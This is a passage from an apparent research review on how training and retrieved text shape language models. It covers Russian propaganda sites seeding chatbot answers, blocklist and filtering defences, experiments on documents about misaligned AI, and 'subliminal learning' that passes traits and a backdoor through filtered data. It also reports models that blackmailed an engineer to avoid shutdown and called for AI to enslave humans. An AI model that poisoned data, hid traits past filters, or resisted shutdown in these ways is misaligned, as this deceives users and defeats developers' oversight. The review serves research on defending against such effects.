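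In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned that the articles were probably flooding training data, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". But many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so an article can reach them without being in their training data. Reports often blur the two routes. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), for example, quotes a NewsGuard statement that refers instead to "retrieved data".

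*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes NewsGuard's interpretation. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating them in two countries to obtain 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, including some of NewsGuard's own questions. The researchers conclude that chatbots use these sites when reliable sources hardly cover a subject, a gap known as a data void.

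A citation is good evidence of live search, and the study suggests that NewsGuard's 33 per cent is unrepresentative of ordinary use. But the study used only 13 questions, so its own 5 per cent is not a reliable general rate either. The concentration on obscure subjects also does not rule out an influence through training. A data void is a subject for which m is close to zero, so planted articles would have most effect there whether they reached the model through live search or training. A propagandist could also create a data void by inventing an event that reliable outlets have no reason to mention.

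Newer chatbots still have trouble with such subjects. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from GDI, an organisation that rates the disinformation risk of websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, including answers that added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers (28 per cent of those that repeated it), and Mistral in about 34 per cent (48 per cent of those that repeated it). Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, Mistral sometimes stated as fact that it had and sometimes answered that there was no evidence. Live search explains these results well, since the claim about Volnoye dated from July 2026 and Claude reported finding only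 Russian state sources.

Evidence about training data is more limited. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If these pages passed filters at the average rate for Olmo 3's web pages, about one in 80, about 500 would end up in a training corpus. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm, but that result concerns a phrase with no competing text, while many of the Pravda pages are about a war that thousands of other outlets cover.

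DFRLab could not test the effect of these pages because the base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text that predates most of them. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising their wording.

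Even counting the network's pages is difficult, because "pravda" means "truth" and is a common name for newspapers. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl with a list of 306 domains and found matching documents from as early as 2013, a decade before the earliest articles in CheckFirst's collection. The search had evidently picked up unrelated sites. Brandizzi estimated that only 2.68 per cent of the matches were "hardcore propaganda".

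The evidence of intent is better for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions. Its leaked documents describe plans for sites resembling Wikipedia that would influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The plans do not show that the method works.

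### Blocklists and other defences

Blocking known sites is the simplest defence, but it is better at keeping the sites out of search results than at keeping their claims out of answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With the list, they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions, at 10 of 34 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Copies of the material on other sites could explain the result.

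Some developers also remove blocklisted sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-weight model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The developers removed sites that were under EU sanctions or on lists of known disinformation sources, including the Pravda network. They still found a lot of propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

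The team filtered out these topics entirely because Russian law punishes dissent on them, which leaves the surviving text one-sided. But the filter also deletes what independent Russian writers say about them, and the team accepts that it may have lost social and cultural nuance.

Graf and colleagues suggest more selective measures. Developers could filter comments separately from the article above them, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page over time to find late additions. Websites could moderate comments more strictly. Some developers use language models to rewrite web pages before training, but this is a poor defence against false claims. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the text meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs.

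It is unclear how well Tilde's filters worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not have the resources to train a second model without the filters, and they did not test the finished model for political bias, partly because most of its languages have no suitable test.

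## Writing about AI and the behaviour of models trained on it

Web text also includes a lot of writing about AI, from film plots in which machines turn on people to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, so descriptions of AI in its training data could affect how it behaves. Researchers call a model misaligned if it works against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. In a 2025 essay, Alex Turner set out the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that models trained on accounts of misaligned AI learn to predict such behaviour from an AI and then behave that way themselves. If the hypothesis is correct, writing about the dangers of AI could make later models more likely to be misaligned.

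### Four models with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of this hypothesis. It compares four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One model learned from this text unfiltered. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligence and repeated some of the remaining text to fill the gap. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus documents written by other models, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other. Both sets include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

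The team tested the models on 4,174 two-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. One question is based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI designs its own successor. The model has to imagine doing the same and choose what the successor will value. It can give the successor the goals its developers have specified or, in the misaligned answer, make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to evaluators to share the developers' goals.

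The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from the textbook and had no matching documents. The team asked every question in four wordings, with the answers in both orders. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer, first as a base model and then as an assistant after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

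| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, matching documents | Assistant told to be helpful, honest and harmless, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Training on documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and much of it remained after post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs raised the base model's rate of misaligned answers by only 6 points and made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered model did, contrary to the hypothesis.

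A model that guessed between the two answers would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is not much evidence that it expected AIs to misbehave. It may often have been unable to tell the answers apart. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer because of its position, and averaging over both orders moves the score of a model with such a preference towards 50 per cent. This effect of position is probably modest. For most wordings, the models chose the first answer between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A model would reach 60 per cent if it chose the first answer automatically on a fifth of the questions. If it otherwise answered like the filtered model, its misaligned rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 35 per cent, which would account for 4 of the 14 points between the filtered and unfiltered models.

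### The same documents, added late

Tice and colleagues also trained models with the documents added only near the end, and these give better evidence that such text can do harm. These models started from the same pretrained version as the unfiltered one, so the comparison is cleaner. With misaligned documents in midtraining only, the base model chose the misaligned answer on 67 per cent of the matching questions and 60 per cent of the held-out ones. With the same documents in a short extra round after midtraining, the figures were 74 and 68 per cent. All four figures are well above chance. After post-training, the two models still chose the misaligned answer on 45 and 46 per cent of the matching questions, compared with 35 per cent for the unfiltered model.

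The late additions came to about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth of what the model with misaligned documents throughout had received. An auditor who ranked the finished assistants' misalignment by counting documents about misaligned AI in their training data would have got the order wrong. The assistant with the most such text was less misaligned than the unfiltered model, while the two with about a tenth as much were more misaligned than the unfiltered model.

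Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. They did not test this, and they trained only one model of each kind, so chance may have affected their results.

### What the filter removed

The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The team had designed it to catch all 230 sample documents about misaligned AI or hostile non-human intelligence, and accepted that it would also produce many false positives. Common triggers included "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers". One discarded document was a podcast transcript that combined an advertisement for a networking course with speculation about war between humans and another intelligent species.

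The filter therefore removed a good deal of ordinary writing about software, science and military affairs, along with neutral and favourable accounts of AI. The filtered model's lower rate is evidence that something in the discarded text mattered, but not that the accounts of misbehaving AI did. A useful control would be a model trained after removing the same amount of technical text, chosen from text that does not describe how AIs behave.

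### How close the documents were to the test

Each matching question had about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the aligned answer in a similar situation, with its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The 9 per cent rate on these questions may partly reflect how well the model had learned the answers.

The held-out questions rule out simple memorisation of the situations. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about many of the same risks. The right answer is also usually obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be harmless, and 99 per cent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A smaller model might do well merely by learning which answer sounds more responsible.

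Tice and colleagues also tried general stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories were less similar to the test than the targeted documents were, and they reduced misaligned choices far less. The team suggests that fiction devotes too many words to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size cannot apply the lessons of an adventure story to a question about its own shutdown.

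Choosing an answer is also different from acting on it, and the team accepts that these models are too weak for realistic tasks. Other results suggest that the change was narrow. The models' scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly differed. When the team fine-tuned all four assistants on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining text gave consistent protection. The model trained on aligned documents then recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Further training on harmless material, mostly code and multiple-choice questions, left the differences between the assistants largely intact.

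Developers can also get a low misalignment score without any of these documents. The ordinary Olmo 3 7B assistant chose the misaligned answer on 15 per cent of the matching questions, only slightly more often than the model trained with aligned documents throughout.

### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice's documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, and a second copy on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy had no extra documents. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and question answering, a large part of it reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

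On Tice's questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller and all three chose the aligned answer far more often than Tice's models had. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

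In the chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI's explanation is that any writing about misalignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more quickly during reinforcement learning. This would also fit Tice's finding that the model with misaligned documents throughout ended below the unfiltered one. But the copy trained on neither skipped the extra stage instead of training on 340 million tokens about something else, so the improvement might come from additional training on almost any text.

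The researchers also note that they added the documents only after pretraining, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that untested kinds of text, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow, might work better. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise a test, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour elsewhere.

### Anthropic's constitution and stories

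Anthropic reports that a different kind of text affected behaviour well beyond questions like those in the documents. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and included almost no tasks involving tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on behaviour it had learned in pretraining to associate with AIs, which they think most likely came from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

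To change these expectations, the team trained base models on new documents and then on ordinary chat examples. Fourteen million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. The stories were about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a round of reinforcement learning.

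This is better evidence of generalisation than Tice's, because the text was much less similar to the test and the test required the model to act. It does not show that science fiction caused the original behaviour. The team removed no science fiction from the pretraining corpus, and stories about good AIs could help even if the model previously had no clear expectation of how an AI should behave.

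Anthropic's experiment differed from OpenAI's in ways that may explain why the effect lasted. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour at length, and many described Claude by name. Its reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to problems. Neither company varied these factors one at a time.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations similar to the blackmail test lowered the rate on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. A model can therefore improve on a test without improving much in general, and this may also be true of the improvement on Tice's matching questions.

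### Timing and later training

More recent experiments varied some of the factors that OpenAI left open. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing. They inserted short comments into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant speaking in the first person judged the preceding text by a written set of values. One model learned from the comments throughout pretraining, and another from the same comments only at the end.

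Among models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the one trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option in unfamiliar dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the one given them late. The gap was only about 4 points for a smaller model with less training. Adding the comments late did not improve choices in these dilemmas compared with leaving them out, but it did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers.

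This appears to conflict with Tice's results, in which late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. The results probably differ because Tice's documents closely resembled the test, while Minder and colleagues tested values in situations the comments had not targeted. The voice of the text may matter too, since third-person comments did little to make the smaller models follow the written values. The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with replies written in the same style as the comments, and the team did not test whether the benefit would last through reinforcement learning.

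A few conflicting examples in later training can undo the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes models that assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. The team trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest crew differed in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) instead favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that rate fell to 13 per cent.

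The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often in conversation, so an output audit based on questions about its principles would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning in another model. The documents had raised charter-following 34 points over a control after fine-tuning on examples, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This supports OpenAI's finding that such effects can fade in post-training, although Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once.

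### From answers to actions

Tice's misaligned documents can affect what a model does, at least when training on them is concentrated. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned the finished assistant Qwen3-32B on them and placed it in a simulation where five agents shared a lake whose fish would run out if they caught too many. Five copies of the original model kept the fish from running out for the full 12 months in every run. When the fine-tuned model replaced one of the copies, only 5 of 15 groups did so.

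The documents describe AIs that scheme, so the hypothesis predicts more than careless overfishing. However, the fine-tuned model rarely planned to deceive the others and often described its own catch as cooperative. This kind of fine-tuning may also disturb cooperation whatever the documents are about. Groups made up entirely of models trained on documents about well-meaning users reached the twelfth month in only 6 of 15 runs, though a single such model among four original models did little harm.

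Text about people had a larger effect. Kumar and colleagues trained other copies on documents that described people using AI to exploit others. One such agent in each group caused all 15 groups to collapse, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others in its first month. Every group also collapsed when the documents avoided describing how the assistant behaves. This bias is indirect, because a skewed account of users changed how the AI behaved.

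Stories with no AI in them can also shape how a model behaves. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from helpful characters, who resemble an assistant, than from dismissive ones. A blocklist of words about AI, like the one Tice's team used, would leave all these stories in the corpus. It would be even less useful against traits that models learn from text with no visible connection to those traits.

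Training on accounts of misbehaving AI can also reduce misbehaviour if the accounts confine it to a special setting. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens about AIs that behave badly only when a made-up marker is present. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the marker in the prompt. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. The method did not work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and a simple instruction during fine-tuning to give bad advice worked better. A corpus audit would have counted the documents as 300 million tokens about misaligned AI, even though they reduced risky advice in the 120-billion-weight model.

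### How far the effect generalises

Tice's and OpenAI's results make it fairly certain that documents about AI can change a model's answers to questions about similar situations. Anthropic's results show that the effect can extend to unfamiliar situations and to actions, but OpenAI's show that it does not always do so. The effect seems most likely to last when the documents give reasons for the behaviour and later training encourages it.

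The evidence that text about good AIs helps is much stronger than the evidence that ordinary writing about bad AIs does harm. The clearest harmful effects came from documents written for the experiments and added late in training. The only evidence from naturally occurring text comes from Tice's filtered model, and that filter also removed articles about neural networks. To test whether science fiction and safety research make assistants misbehave, researchers would need to train one model on the original data and another on the same data with only the accounts of misaligned AI replaced by similar writing on other subjects. They would then need to give both models full post-training and test them as agents. Nobody has yet reported doing this with a large model.

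## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's writing, although the writing never mentions the trait. Auditors who count, classify or search documents assume that what a model learns from a text is related to its content, and subliminal learning is an exception. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) first reported the effect, and Nature published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The effect matters because developers now train on a great deal of text that models wrote, including much of Olmo 3's midtraining data.

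### Learning to like owls from numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

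Students also picked up harmful behaviour in this way. A teacher that gave malicious answers wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists still began to give harmful answers. The same effect appeared with more realistic material, such as the misaligned teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and seemed harmless, but the student trained on it became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

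The evidence suggests that the trait did not spread through references the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search the data for the trait, and neither method reliably found it. Stronger evidence is that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A veiled reference to owls should have influenced any capable model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same checkpoint.

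### Why imitation can carry a trait

The study includes a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, and the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, the student does not move away from the teacher. This holds no matter which inputs the student is trained on.

A sketch of the argument needs only one input, x. Let Δ_T be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output on x with respect to the weights. For a small step, the teacher's output on x changes by about JΔ_T. The student begins with the old output, so JΔ_T is also the gap it has to close. A gradient step that reduces half the squared gap, with learning rate η, is

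Δ_S = η Jᵀ(JΔ_T).

The dot product of the two steps is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The two steps are at right angles only if the teacher's training did not change its output on x.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is a − b, and the number it outputs is 3a + b. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, −0.1), which raises both its preference for owls and its number to 0.2. A student starting from the same model and trained only on that number takes a step in the direction (3, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, its weights move to (0.06, 0.02), so it outputs exactly the teacher's number and its preference for owls rises to 0.04. If the student were built on a different model, whose number is a + 3b, its weights would move to (0.02,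 0.06). It would also output the teacher's number, but its preference for owls would fall to −0.04.

The theorem covers one small step and does not specify how far the student moves. In the main experiment, the student took many steps and learned from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's exact probabilities, and the teacher's liking for owls came from a prompt. The theorem therefore only partly explains the result. A test on a small image classifier is closer to the theory. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it also learned to recognise digits.

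In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside the language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. The prompt about loving an animal had much the same effect as adding such a vector, and students trained on the teacher's number lists learned a similar one. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the vector while the teacher wrote its lists, the students barely picked up the preference. The same preference changes the numbers a model writes in different ways depending on the model, which would explain why a student built on a different model from the teacher learns little.

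### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning*, the clearest results came from OpenAI's models, while those from open models were less consistent. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, one way of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per animal and varied the LoRA rank, which limits the number of directions in which the adapter can change each weight matrix. The effect was weak at very low ranks, grew as the rank increased, and then shrank again. For cats, the rate peaked at 39.0 per cent at rank 8 and fell to 1.4 per cent at rank 128. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference.

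The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students in the table below were trained under Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. The table shows how often they named wolves under three different prompts. Without this training, the model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
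|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT named instead of Qwen | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The rates in the last two rows hardly change with rank, so they probably reflect how each prompt affects the model's choice of animal more than what the student learned. The researchers also switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which produced most of the effect. Switching the adapter off only at that word removed nearly all of the effect, so the student had learned something closer to a backdoor triggered by "Qwen" than to a general preference for wolves.

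These results do not overturn the ones from GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether it uses LoRA or how its settings compare with their own. An effect limited to LoRA would still matter, because many developers use LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They point out that the earlier comparison used one learning rate for every rank, although low-rank adapters need a higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared and the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference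 strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones. They suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change to the model, which training is more likely to make when the model cannot easily memorise the individual lists.

This reply shows that subliminal learning does not require LoRA, but it may overstate the risk in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that passed on the trait most strongly, whereas an ordinary developer would be more likely to choose the one that best predicted held-out data. With learning rates chosen the second way, the students' acquired liking for cats and dolphins still declined with rank, but they acquired little liking for owls or dogs at any rank. The students also had the same system prompt in training and testing, so the experiments do not answer the objection about prompts.

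Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small base models instead of assistants and also found the effect under full fine-tuning. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, it happened in 19 per cent, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary.

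Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match those frequencies. The random lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An auditor could easily measure the frequencies, but would find nothing in them to suggest an animal.

### Ordinary sentences and more complex traits

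Developers rarely train models on lists of random numbers, but they do train them on text that models have rewritten. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on paraphrases by a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 4 points for three other animals.

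The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points relative to the neutral version. A corpus audit would have scored the stance of these documents on dolphins at about −1 and predicted a fall.

A student model sometimes picks up the subject of its teacher's attitude but not whether the teacher loves or hates it. In Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers if their teacher hated cats and 42 per cent if it loved them, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. However, students did pick up the teacher's attitude to the colour crimson, which they named as their favourite 65 per cent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 per cent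 if the teacher hated it.

A teacher model can also pass on traits more complicated than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent on letter counting, but a student built on a different model did not improve. The researchers also passed on a backdoor, a habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. It learned this from number lists together with the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A student trained on the finished text alone needed about 50 times as many lists, and its rate peaked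 at 17.0 per cent.

Some signals that seem hidden are visible in the text. In phantom transfer, a variant of the experiment, a teacher with a bias answers everyday instructions and a filter removes answers that refer to the bias. Feng and colleagues examined one such data set, from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers. They generated new data and filtered it with a different model, and students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. This variant also works between unrelated models, as expected if part of the signal is in the meaning of the words.

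### Broad misalignment from insecure code

The misaligned teacher in *Subliminal Learning* had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, which also poses a problem for auditors. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The highest rate among the models they tested was about 50 per cent.

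A control experiment suggests why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. The researchers kept the same code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws alone were not the cause. The original model seems to have learned to behave, in other contexts too, like the sort of assistant that would secretly give dangerous code to a trusting user.

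Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore an affected model. Harmless training content can also lead a model to generalise in this way. Nief and colleagues mention models that learned outdated names for birds and sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when those names were used.

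Another explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Feng and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues confined a model's bad behaviour to the subject of its training by penalising departures from the original model's answers. But in Feng and colleagues' own experiments, related penalties made subliminal learning stronger, so a developer cannot assume that a precaution that stops bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects will also prevent subliminal learning.

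### Finding a signal that nobody can read

An auditor could find insecure code with an ordinary security scanner, but it is harder to predict that training on the code will change what a model says about humans and AI. Training on the same code is harmless when the user in the examples has asked for it, so counting flawed programs would not separate the two cases. A more useful test is to fine-tune a small model on the suspect data and another on similar control data, then question both about unrelated subjects.

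A model may be able to find a trait in number lists where a human reader cannot. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the fact that a model predicts the teacher's lists best when given the teacher's instruction. Their program first searches for a prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that helps the model predict the lists best. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that most improve its predictions. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

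The method worked even on lists that had barely changed a student's preferences. Whether a student acquires a trait evidently depends on how it learns as well as on the data, so a trial run with one set of training settings could miss a trait that the data would pass on under other settings. But Hu and colleagues tested only data that they had built to carry a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect. Nobody knows how well the method would work on a mixed corpus of trillions of tokens.

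### How far this applies to pretraining

The experiments on language models described here all began with a model that already had some pretraining. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of generated examples, and in most of them the student trained on little else. In pretraining, one model's writing would be mixed with text from millions of other sources, and Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers weakened phantom transfer. Pretraining also normally starts from random weights, so the new model does not share a starting point with the models whose text it reads. The weak transfer between unrelated models is therefore a better guide to what would happen in pretraining.

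Conditions are more favourable for passing on traits this way when a company trains a new version of a model on text from a closely related model, which can happen in midtraining and post-training. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the effect matters there. Real training sets are larger and more varied than theirs, and may also mention the trait explicitly.

The evidence for emergent misalignment also comes from fine-tuning. The web contains plenty of insecure code, but it comes from many authors and appears in many contexts, including warnings and corrections, whereas the fine-tuning examples all show one assistant deceiving its users. Pretraining might still affect how easily a model becomes misaligned later, but the different accounts of AI in Tice's pretraining data did not consistently protect models against later training on bad advice.

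### Recording which model wrote a text

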